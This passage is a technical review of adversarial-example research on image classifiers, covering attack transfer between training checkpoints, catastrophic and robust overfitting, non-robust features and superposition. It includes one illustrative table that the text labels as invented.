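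The networks with other seeds are a demanding comparison, since they have the same architecture, data and training method as $T$. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), attacks computed on a copy of the detector trained with a new seed fooled the original, and attacks that used several copies worked almost as well as a direct attack. Attacks made on neighbouring epochs transferred better than attacks made on other seeds, so a shared training history increases transfer beyond the effect of shared data and architecture.

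Zheng and colleagues then spread a single attack over several epochs. On CIFAR-10, the attack starts with the original image and alters it with one gradient step on each checkpoint in turn, from nine epochs earlier to the current network. Only one of the ten steps uses the current network, yet the attack raised that network's loss as much as twelve steps of ordinary PGD. On MNIST, one step on each of 40 checkpoints matched 35 ordinary steps. If the step sizes were the same, a step on an old checkpoint raised the current network's loss about as much as a step on the current network itself.

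They reason that the parameters change little between epochs, so neighbouring checkpoints should have similar decision boundaries. The results support this for late training, but they don't show that the boundary hardly moves, because an attack with a large budget can still work after the boundary has moved. In the earlier linear example, with a budget of 1 and a boundary 0.3 away, the boundary could turn by up to 72 degrees before the old attack stopped working. Repeating the test at smaller budgets would measure the movement more precisely.

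Early in training, the parameters change drastically, and a perturbation soon points to where the boundary used to be. Zheng and colleagues therefore discard the accumulated perturbations every ten epochs on CIFAR-10, but never on MNIST. The learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter update, probably matters as much as the epoch number. In their CIFAR-10 runs, it was 0.1 for the first 30 of 40 epochs and 0.001 for the last five, so a late epoch may move the boundary far less than an early one.

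The accumulated attack can also be used for training, by adding one new step per epoch to each image's previous perturbation. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way had 50.96% accuracy under twenty-step PGD, compared with 22.3% for a network trained on one fresh step per image. Training usually shifts and flips the images at random, so the method has to undo those changes before it stores a perturbation. Without this correction, accuracy was 42.55%. The perturbations evidently depend on precise alignment with the image, as earlier tests of shifted perturbations also showed.

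### Attacks from every saved epoch

Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, used much earlier checkpoints. They trained networks for 100 epochs on a mixture of unaltered images and single-step FGSM examples, and saved a checkpoint after every epoch. The target was the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. They computed FGSM examples on every checkpoint at a range of budgets, and plotted the target's accuracy against the source's epoch. They summarised the results as worst-case performance, the lowest accuracy that any source epoch produced at a given budget.

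After single-step training, the finished network did well on examples from late checkpoints and much worse on examples from early ones. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the lowest accuracy was 56.09% at a perturbation size of 8/255. Vivek and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the degenerate solution, in which a network lowers its training loss by weakening the attacks generated from it. The early checkpoints predate this, so attacks made on them still work.

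The table gives the lowest accuracy for each training method. The ensemble rows cover three networks, each trained with a different set of fixed source networks.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | CIFAR-100, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.2% | 9.34% | 7.09% | 4.8% |
| Single-step | 56.09% | 22.87% | 44.04% | 18.58% |
| Ensemble | 54.0–56.1% | 31.0–34.8% | 35.7–37.4% | 14.3–16.0% |
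| Gray-box (the proposed remedy) | 79.28% | 60.81% | 65.43% | 67.41% |

Ensemble adversarial training had reduced errors on adversarial examples made on other networks, but it gave little protection against examples made on earlier checkpoints of the same network. On CIFAR-100, where all the methods used the same architecture, the ensemble-trained networks did worse against these than the network given plain single-step training.

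The lowest accuracy in such a plot is only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may lower it. PGD, for example, can break networks trained on FGSM examples almost completely. Each of the 100 accuracies is also an average over images for a single source, so counting an image as correct only when the network classifies it correctly under the attacks from every source would probably give a lower figure.

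### Testing the proposed remedy

Gray-box adversarial training adds attacks from earlier checkpoints to the training data. It saves the network each time the training loss has fallen by another 0.2, until the loss drops below 0.5. Each batch combines unaltered images, FGSM examples from the current network and FGSM examples from one saved version. Training switches to another saved version every quarter of an epoch. Vivek and colleagues chose when to save based on loss because versions with very different losses should produce more varied attacks.

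The remedy has by far the highest scores in the table, but the training and the test use nearly the same attack. Both use FGSM examples made on earlier versions of the network, so the high scores don't show that the network would be robust to PGD.

The CIFAR-100 results give a more specific reason for doubt. The lowest accuracy was 65.43% at 8/255 but 67.41% at 16/255. Every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget:

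$$\text{robust accuracy at } 16/255 \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy at } 8/255 \;\le\; 65.43\%$$

The attacks at 16/255 therefore missed adversarial examples that the attacks at 8/255 had found. In the same paper, Vivek and colleagues describe label leaking as higher accuracy on larger perturbations than on smaller ones, a description that fits their own network.

On CIFAR-10 the scores do fall as the budget grows, but 79.28% at 8/255 is still suspiciously high. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept only 56.1% accuracy under white-box FGSM at the same budget. The comparison is rough because the two networks have different architectures. But when a defence that needs less compute beats PGD training by 23 points in a test that uses only single-step attacks, it has probably weakened those attacks. Running PGD on the finished network and its checkpoints would test this directly.

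### Undertrained sources

Early checkpoints can also be better sources for attacks on undefended networks. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) trained several undefended architectures on CIFAR-10 for about 90 epochs and used their checkpoints to attack separately trained networks. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.05, or about 13/255. With a ResNet18 source and a multi-step momentum attack, the best intermediate checkpoint cut the accuracy of another ResNet18 to 2.23%, compared with 15.63% for the fully trained source (the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss). For a GoogLeNet target, the figures were 5.62% and 26.64%.

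Miller and Vosoughi attacked checkpoints from every third epoch of one ResNet18 and tested the adversarial examples on checkpoints from every third epoch of another. Sources from roughly epochs 20 to 40 were the most effective against targets of almost every age. The advantage also appeared on ImageNet, although it was smaller for most pairs and nearly absent when MobileNetV2 was the source.

These results affect how much a transfer test can show about a defence. For an attacker without access to the target, an earlier checkpoint of a copy may be a much stronger source of adversarial examples than the fully trained copy, which evaluators commonly take to be the strongest available. Saving this checkpoint while training the copy requires no extra training runs.

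The effect vanished between two adversarially trained ResNet18s that could withstand multi-step attacks, but remained for networks trained on FGSM examples that could not. Miller and Vosoughi argue that this casts doubt on Vivek and colleagues' explanation that adversarial training leads a network to generate weak attacks. However, that explanation is about networks that only seem robust. A network that is actually robust has not learned to generate weak attacks, so its early checkpoints should have no advantage, as the experiment found.

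The undefended networks are a bigger problem for that explanation. Ordinary training includes no attack, so a network gains nothing by weakening one, yet its early checkpoints are still better sources. Miller and Vosoughi propose two other causes:

- **Gradient similarity.** The source's gradients become much more like other networks' gradients soon after epoch 30, when the learning rate falls.
- **Curvature.** The source's loss becomes more sharply curved later in training, and an attack can get stuck on peaks that exist only on that network.

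Gradient similarity often stayed high long after transfer had declined, so it alone can't explain the decline. Curvature fits better, since it had a local minimum at the best source epoch for every architecture except MobileNetV2. Momentum, which helps an attack escape local peaks, also improved transfer more when curvature was higher. These are correlations, because nobody changed the curvature while holding the rest of training fixed, but they agree with earlier evidence that models with jagged loss surfaces make poor sources.

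Each explanation can be right for some networks, and the white-box result can distinguish them. If a late checkpoint's attack succeeds on that checkpoint but fails on others, the attack has overfitted to its source. If it fails on its source while attacks from earlier checkpoints succeed, the late checkpoint has masked gradients. Robust networks need not have either problem, so the absence of the effect between them doesn't favour either explanation.

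When the task changes between checkpoints, attacks made on later checkpoints can transfer better. *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning* (2025) studied networks that learn new classes in successive stages. Attacks from earlier stages still fooled the final network, but attacks from later stages worked better. In *TRAP* (2026), which attacks robot-control models, an attack computed on a fine-tuned checkpoint succeeded 48.05% of the time on that checkpoint and 18.39% on the pretrained version. The practical threat is an attacker using a public pretrained model to attack a private fine-tuned one, which this result doesn't measure. Neither result concerns a defended classifier.

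### Catastrophic overfitting

The dips in the single-step plots come from networks that may have lost their robustness partway through training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this loss catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on single-step attacks at 8/255 and tested them with 50-step PGD and ten restarts. A network whose training attacks always started from the original image had 85.18% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.00% under PGD. When they stopped training early, based on PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images, the network had 38.86% accuracy under PGD.

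Without early stopping, single-step training that started each attack from a random point and took a step of 10/255 gave 46.06% accuracy under PGD. With a step of 16/255, accuracy again ended at 0.00%, so the random start did not prevent collapse at every step size.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, examined slices through the decision boundary before and after catastrophic overfitting. In their FGSM run, it occurred at around epoch 13, when accuracy under FGSM suddenly rose on both training and test images while test accuracy under PGD fell sharply. Afterwards, a new boundary crossed the path of the FGSM perturbation, and small FGSM perturbations fooled the network more often than full-size ones.

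Suppose, for example, that as an image moves along the FGSM direction, the network classifies it correctly up to 2/255, wrongly from 2/255 to 6/255, and correctly again beyond that. An FGSM step of 8/255 jumps over the wrong region, so training on the resulting example no longer corrects the errors there. A multi-step attack with smaller steps can land inside that region. An attack from an older checkpoint may also succeed, because it moves the image in a different direction, along which the network may not return to the correct label.

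*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, November 2026) records catastrophic overfitting much more closely, with checkpoints every 25 to 100 batches. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the training attack and a PGD perturbation fell from 0.82 to zero. Accuracy under a weaker attack of three small steps rose to 86%, which wrongly suggested that the model had become more robust.

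Pan also kept a running average of the parameters during training. Networks that used these averaged parameters had 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD throughout the collapse. He then tested networks along a straight line in parameter space from the average to the collapsed network. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along the whole line, but the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. Minimising the training loss therefore does almost nothing to bring the parameters back.

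This limits what one can infer from neighbouring checkpoints. Zheng and colleagues expected neighbouring checkpoints to have similar decision boundaries because the parameters change slowly, and the transfer rates for PGD-trained networks were consistent with this. Under single-step training, however, a short stretch of batches can leave the training loss nearly unchanged while creating large regions of misclassified inputs around each image. The speed at which the boundary moves therefore has to be measured for each training method, at the points in training where it might change abruptly.

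Before the term was in wide use, Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling*, found a simple way to see the problem begin. They tracked the ratio

$$R_\varepsilon = \frac{\text{loss on FGSM examples}}{\text{loss on the unaltered images}}$$

When $R_\varepsilon$ is below 1, the attack makes the correct label more likely. On MNIST, the ratio rose at first, then declined, falling below 1 after about 2,000 training iterations. When the decline began, the network's loss started to rise on a separate set of adversarial examples computed on an ordinarily trained network. Neither the decline in the ratio nor the rise in loss appeared in a run with PGD training.

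Researchers still disagree about what causes this collapse. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, triggered it deliberately by adding a faint pattern to each CIFAR-10 image, with a different pattern for each class. Single-step training with a perturbation budget of 4/255 or 6/255 is normally stable, but it collapsed when the pattern was about as strong as the budget. In one such run, the network used both the photographs and the patterns before the collapse, but only the patterns afterwards. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that collapse is a shortcut that lets a network keep easy features and avoid learning harder, more robust ones. Because they changed only the data, not the training method, their results are strong evidence that the data can cause a collapse, but they don't show that every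 natural collapse has the same cause.

The starting parameters may matter too. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) fine-tuned a Swin transformer, a type of image-recognition network, from parameters that were already robust. Plain FGSM training caused no collapse at 4/255 or 8/255, and it remained stable even at 32/255 when they retrained only the final layer. A ResNet-50 that they trained from scratch at 8/255 ended with almost no robustness to PGD, but the different architecture may explain some or all of that contrast.

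### Robust overfitting

PGD-trained networks also lose robustness if training runs too long, but gradually. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the learning rate was first cut at epoch 100, and fell to 48.6% by the end of training. Robust performance on the training images improved throughout. On ImageNet at 4/255, robust test accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

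Catastrophic overfitting occurs when a classifier overfits to the attack used in training and loses its robustness to stronger attacks, on both training and test images. In robust overfitting, the attack still works as intended, but the classifier overfits to the training images, so the robustness it learns on them carries over less and less to new images. Rice and colleagues found that single-step training can also cause robust overfitting, so one training run could show both.

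Robust overfitting makes comparisons between defences unreliable when the defences stop training at different points. Rice and colleagues showed that PGD training with early stopping could match TRADES, a newer method whose reported gain had depended on an early checkpoint. They chose the best checkpoints by test accuracy, so those figures are slightly optimistic. Part of the advantage that Zheng and colleagues reported may also come from when training stopped, since their method trained for only 40 epochs while the competing methods followed their own recommended settings.

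Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, offer an explanation based on differences between checkpoints. Some features help identify several classes, as wheels do for both cars and trucks. Wei et al. measured how much each internal feature contributed to each class's score on adversarial examples from that class, then compared the results between classes. The overlap between classes grew until epoch 108 of 200, the most robust checkpoint, and had dropped sharply by the end of training.

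One proposed explanation is that the training labels cause this drop. A wheel raises the score for "truck" as well as "car", and training penalises the network for any confidence in the wrong class. Once the loss is low, the network can lower it further by ignoring wheels and relying on a feature found only in cars. It then has less evidence to use when an attack disrupts that feature. Training with softer labels from a second network, which can give some weight to related classes, preserved the overlap and reduced robust overfitting. This fits the explanation, but softer labels could also help in other ways, and the overlap measure doesn't show by itself that losing common features causes the fall in robustness.

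### A checkpoint-by-checkpoint table

A table with source checkpoints as rows and target checkpoints as columns can distinguish these failures. The numbers below are invented. Run A trains on single-step attacks, and catastrophic overfitting occurs between its middle and late checkpoints. Run B trains on PGD, and robust overfitting occurs over the same period. The first three rows give each target's test accuracy under single-step attacks made on each source. The source and target always come from the same run, and all the attacks have the same budget. White-box results are in bold.

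| | A: early | A: middle | A: late | B: early | B: middle | B: late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source: early | **50%** | 55% | 58% | **52%** | 63% | 66% |
| Source: middle | 54% | **52%** | 55% | 60% | **58%** | 63% |
| Source: late | 68% | 72% | **90%** | 66% | 64% | **53%** |
| No attack | 70% | 75% | 85% | 78% | 82% | 85% |
| White-box PGD, test images | 42% | 44% | 0% | 47% | 53% | 46% |
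| White-box PGD, training images | 45% | 48% | 0% | 50% | 62% | 85% |

In Run A, the late network correctly classifies 90% of the adversarial examples made on it, which is higher than its accuracy without an attack. Examples made on the middle checkpoint reduce its accuracy to 55%, so the attack on the late network is failing to find adversarial examples that exist. The "late" row shows that examples made on the late network are also weak against the other checkpoints, lowering the accuracy of the early and middle ones by only 2 and 3 points. White-box PGD reduces the late network's accuracy to 0% on both test and training images.

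In Run B, the white-box attack lowers accuracy the most in every column. Examples made on the late checkpoint still lower the other two checkpoints' accuracy by 12 and 18 points, so its gradients remain useful for attacks. Between the middle and late checkpoints, accuracy under PGD falls from 53% to 46% on test images but rises from 62% to 85% on training images. This difference shows robust overfitting, which can't be identified from the transfer rows alone because they contain no training images.

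An undefended network would give a third pattern if its late checkpoints had only become poor sources of transferable adversarial examples. A multi-step attack on a late checkpoint would bring that checkpoint's accuracy close to zero but lower the accuracy of other networks less than an attack on an earlier checkpoint would. The near-zero accuracy in the bold cell would show that the attack works on its source, which would rule out the masking seen in Run A.

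The table needs both PGD and FGSM attacks. If every row used PGD, the late checkpoint in Run A would have 0% accuracy under its own attack, so no transfer attack could lower it further and the reversal would disappear. If every row used FGSM, a reader would see the reversal but couldn't tell that the network had lost all its robustness. As before, a column without a reversal doesn't prove that the network is robust.

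Vivek and colleagues plotted the equivalent of one column of such a table, with the finished network as the only target. Their plots can reveal masking at the end of training, but finding when it started would require columns for intermediate targets. Checkpoints saved once per epoch may also be too far apart to show the onset. In Pan's runs, the training attack and the PGD perturbation diverged over 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell, and the main fall took only about 75 batches.

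For runs with known collapse, Pan uses a definition that anyone can check against a training log. Accuracy under ten-step PGD on validation images must drop by more than 30 points in one epoch and stay below 10% for the next three, while FGSM accuracy remains above 30%. Robust overfitting would not meet this definition because its decline is too slow. But one of his runs collapsed on the test images while its PGD accuracy on the validation images stayed high. An evaluator should therefore fill in the table with results from images that nobody used to train the network or choose its checkpoints.

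## Whether transfer comes from real patterns in the data

Separately trained networks may share adversarial examples because they learn the same fragile patterns from their data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested this idea by training a network on images whose labels matched only their adversarial perturbations. The network learned to classify ordinary photographs, which is hard to explain unless the perturbations contain real information about the classes. Later work found other adversarial examples that contain almost no such information and do not transfer.

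### Useful features and robust features

In this account, a feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree under the worst allowed perturbation:

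$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta \in S}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second, even with γ set to zero.

Suppose a measure of furriness and a faint texture both agree with the label by 0.5 on average. If an attack can lower furriness by at most 0.1 and the texture by 2, furriness still averages 0.4 under attack, while the texture averages −1.5 and indicates the wrong class. Nothing in ordinary training favours furriness, because both features predict the label equally well on unaltered images. A perturbation that reverses the texture should fool every network that relies on it. This explanation offers a reason for the similarities between networks that the linear and boundary-based explanations describe.

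### Training on relabelled adversarial examples

Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they picked a target class and altered the image with 100 steps of PGD, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, to make the ResNet-50 predict that class. They then relabelled the altered image with the target class. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on this set in the usual way and tested it on unaltered test images with the correct labels.

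In one version they chose the target class at random. In the other they always used the next class in the list, so they labelled every cat "deer" and every dog "frog". They also repeated the experiment with an ℓ2 budget of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine kinds of animal.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
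| Altered, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 column is easier to interpret, because the dataset's ten classes are the same size and guessing scores 10%. In Restricted ImageNet, 118 of the 203 original classes are dogs. If the test images keep that proportion, always answering "dog" would score about 58%, although a network would not learn to do that from either altered training set.

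A weakness of the random version is that robust features can leak into the perturbations. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, attributes at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy to this leakage. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, give the example of a robust feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that the attack can shift by 0.1. Random relabelling makes the feature average zero in both new classes. The attack then shifts the average to 0.1 for images labelled "cat" and −0.1 for those labelled "dog", and a network can learn from that small difference.

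A fixed relabelling rule prevents this. If every dog is relabelled "cat", the attack raises the feature only from −1 to −0.9, so a network that relied on it would get ordinary test images wrong. The 43.7% is therefore better evidence than the 63.3%. The new network could have fitted its training data perfectly by learning to label pictures of cats "deer", and would have scored about zero on the correct labels. But it gave the correct label to 43.7% of test images and the shifted label to only 16.2%, so it had learned more from the perturbations than from the visible content of the photographs.

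As a control, Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network. New networks trained on those images reached only 25.2% accuracy with random targets and 5.8% with the fixed rule, where they predicted the shifted label 65.5% of the time. An attack of this size rarely changes a defended network's label, so these perturbations added little that predicts the target class. Running PGD on the images therefore can't by itself explain the result with the ordinary ResNet-50.

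### From learning to transfer

To connect these features with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the altered CIFAR-10 images with the fixed rule. They also trained each architecture on the original data and measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled it. The ResNet-50's examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from the altered images. The pattern also held for targeted attacks, where an example counted only if the second network gave the chosen wrong label.

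"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" concludes that transfer can arise because different networks learn similar non-robust features. It reports that, across five architectures, those that learned more from a ResNet-50's adversarial perturbations were also fooled more often by its adversarial examples. Five architectures are few for a correlation, and one that resembles a ResNet-50 might score high on both measures because of its design. But the paper's relabelling result doesn't depend on the correlation. If training on images perturbed towards "deer" and relabelled as deer teaches a new network to recognise real deer, the perturbations must contain something that predicts deer, and another network trained on the original photographs could have learned the same thing.

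### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objected that PGD tends to find features because it follows the gradient, which points partly towards real properties of the target class. For example, a step from "dog" towards "plane" may make the picture bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. The rest of the gradient may be specific to the network under attack.

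To isolate that second part, he trained ten more ResNet-18s, identical to the source $f$ except for their random starting weights. His attack minimises

$$L(f, x+\delta, t) + \mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

where $t$ is the target class, $y$ is the true class and $f_i$ is one of the ten copies. The first term pushes the source towards the wrong label, and the second keeps the copies on the right one. He then tried the examples on a newly trained ResNet-18 that had played no part in the attack, and he repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule. His budgets were 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 2.5 in the ℓ2 norm, the latter five times the budget of Ilyas and colleagues. The first two columns count only examples that received the target label, and the last two give the accuracy of networks trained on the examples.

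| Attack | Source fooled | New network fooled | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new attack worked on the source almost every time, but its examples hardly transferred. A new network trained on them learned the shifted labels from the visible pictures and nothing about the target classes. The attack required the ten copies to resist the examples, so it is more informative that an eleventh copy also resisted them and that such examples existed for nearly every image within an ordinary perturbation budget.

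The second term of the loss might have distorted the result of the relabelling test by strengthening features of the true class, which would then carry the wrong label. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the test with random targets, so that features of the true class had no connection to the new label. Accuracy was 11.3% for Nakkiran's examples, about the level of guessing, compared with 62.0% for ordinary PGD examples. Nakkiran's examples therefore probably lack useful features of the target class.

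Nakkiran also built a task whose data, he argues, have no non-robust features. The images are all white or all black, with small random changes to the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can separate the images perfectly even under ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test image. The same network was robust after a single epoch, before it had memorised the wrong labels, so the vulnerability in this task came from overfitting.

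His other objection is to the formal definition of non-robust features. Any robust feature can be modified by adding a term that is zero on every natural image but changes sharply just beside it. The new feature agrees with the old one on all real data, but a tiny perturbation can reverse it. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features under this definition, so we can learn nothing about the data from their existence. Engstrom and colleagues accept that their formal framework permits such artificial features, but reply that these could not produce the experimental result. An attack would reverse only the useless added term, and a network trained on the relabelled images would still connect the robust part with the wrong class.

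Nakkiran concludes that "whether adversarial examples are features or bugs depends on how you find them", where a bug is a defect of one trained network. Engstrom and colleagues largely agree. They say their claim was that fixing defects will not remove adversarial examples as long as networks rely on useful but fragile patterns, not that adversarial examples come only from features. They also count his experiment as support, since the examples that don't transfer are the ones networks learn nothing from, and his dataset falls on the trend line for the five architectures.

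Their reply is weaker on one point. They argue that if PGD perturbations contained only a trace of useful features, a new network would mostly learn the shifted labels from the photographs, but their network predicted the correct labels more often. In Nakkiran's ℓ∞ version of the same test, which used plain PGD, the network predicted the shifted labels more often (40.4%, against 23.7% for the correct ones). How much a network relies on non-robust features evidently depends on the attack and the training settings.

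### How often attacks find each kind

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how many ordinary PGD examples use features of the data. For each attacked network they trained four copies from other random seeds, averaged the copies' outputs, and measured how far the average moved between the original image and the adversarial example. They divided this by the typical distance between two unaltered images from the same pair of classes. A score of 1 means the average moves as far as it typically does between, for example, a real cat and a real deer, and a score near 0 means the example works only on the attacked network.

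The table covers ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 under targeted 100-step PGD. "Isolated" is the share of successful adversarial examples with a score below 0.10.

| ℓ∞ budget | Undefended: robust accuracy | Undefended: isolated | Adversarially trained: robust accuracy | Adversarially trained: isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 83.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
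| 16/255 | – | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

With a small budget, PGD can often only exploit a defect of the one network. Once the budget is large enough to reverse features of the data, PGD nearly always reverses them instead. These shares describe only the examples PGD finds, and others may exist. At 8/255, PGD found almost no isolated examples on the undefended network, although Nakkiran's attack produced non-transferring examples on 98.6% of images at that budget.

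The score measures transfer, so it cannot independently prove that features cause transfer. As a separate check, Crawford and colleagues took adversarial examples with a budget of 16/255 and applied the random crops, flips, small rotations and colour changes used in training. Ordinary PGD examples kept the target label 95.1% of the time, much as a real object would keep its label. Examples made with Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time and usually went back to the original label.

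The isolated examples also lie in sharp dips of the loss, which fits the earlier evidence that models with jagged loss surfaces are poor sources for transfer. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours parameters whose neighbours also have a low loss, cut the share of isolated examples at 3/255 from 39.6% to 16.2%. The average ℓ∞ perturbation needed to reverse features of the data stayed at 0.013, so the two weaknesses can change separately. Adversarial training raised that average to 0.051.

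### Other ways of learning from images

A feature that helps one kind of network may not help another. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, using another dataset from the 2019 paper. Each image in it is made by slightly changing an unrelated image until an ordinary network's internal representation of it resembles that of, say, a particular cat, then labelling the result "cat". Ilyas and colleagues had found that a network trained with labels on such images classified 87.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

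Li and colleagues also trained networks by three methods that use no labels. Contrastive learning matches differently cropped and coloured versions of the same picture, masked-image modelling fills in hidden patches, and diffusion training removes added noise. They fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved on natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio among the four training methods was 0.307, compared with 0.791 for a dataset built in the same way from an adversarially trained network. On Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class collection, the corresponding ratios were 0.134 and 0.672.

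Transfer followed the same division, with attacks passing easily between three architectures trained with labels but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when both were ResNet-50s. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a training method, not "real" features.

The transfer result is valuable, but the evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. The networks trained on labels classified unaltered natural photographs, so the patterns must occur in those photographs and predict their classes. In the constructed images, most of the visible content comes from an unrelated picture. A method that learns without labels is likely to represent that content and discard the faint pattern added to it. Its failure is therefore evidence that it doesn't readily learn the pattern, but doesn't show that the pattern is absent.

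The attack's objective also explains part of the poor transfer. In one test, examples that Li and colleagues computed to disrupt contrastive learning lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simplified attack, which pushed the network's representation of an image away from its original position, lowered accuracy to 33.2%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between training methods is not absolute.

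### The superposition account

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause inside the network. They use "feature" differently, to mean a direction in a layer's activation space that represents some property of the input. A layer with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions. But if most features are absent from most inputs, a network can store many more than $n$ features by letting their directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition.

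The cost is interference. Let $v_i$ be the direction of feature $i$, scaled to length 1, and $a_i$ its activation. When the network reads feature $j$ from the layer's activations $h$, it gets

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

On ordinary inputs few features are active, so the sum is small, but an attacker can make it large. If 50 other features each overlap with feature $j$ by 0.1, raising each by 0.2 raises the reading of $j$ by 1, although each contributes only 0.02. The arithmetic resembles that of the original linear explanation, with overlapping features in place of pixels.

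Gorton and Lewis tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition and, apart from one dip, vulnerability. Adversarial training reduced superposition. The researchers could measure superposition exactly and change either quantity in these networks, so the evidence that each affects the other is good.

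The evidence from real networks is weaker. Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a ResNet-18, so Gorton and Lewis compared versions adversarially trained on ImageNet with different perturbation budgets. They estimated superposition from how well a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as combinations of a few learned features, could reconstruct each version's activations. It reconstructed those of the more robust versions better, which suggests they have less superposition, but activations that vary in simpler ways might also be easier to reconstruct. In the last stage, PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many of the autoencoder's features as unaltered images did, while FGSM examples activated only 1.02 times as many.

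None of these experiments measured transfer. Gorton and Lewis only list transfer and the relabelling result among the phenomena that superposition could explain. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer in toy classifiers with fewer internal dimensions than classes. If one network's feature directions are a rotated copy of another's, the features overlap by the same amounts in both networks, and the best perturbation of the input is also the same. Transfer should therefore depend on whether two networks arrange their features alike.

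Experiments on toy classifiers varied the correlations between inputs and measured how often attacks transferred between networks trained from different seeds. When the inputs were independent, the networks arranged their features differently and attacks transferred 5% of the time. The rate rose to 33% when inputs tended to occur in pairs, and to 98% when correlations ran through all the classes. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, and so didn't need superposition, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. In these classifiers, superposition alone was enough to make a network vulnerable, but attacks rarely transferred unless the data made the networks arrange their features in a similar way.

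For image classifiers, the evidence is indirect. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and found that the overlaps between class directions in the final layer were similar across seeds, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99. When the layer before the output had only two dimensions, these overlaps predicted an attack's side effects on other classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions for the ten classes, the correlation fell to 0.16. They state that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but has not been shown to be necessary.

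In a follow-up, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) connects this account with non-robust features. The toy networks were given 30 strong features to represent robust ones and 70 weak features to represent non-robust ones. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity level tested, even where ordinary training kept all 100. The networks then needed less superposition because they had fewer features to store.

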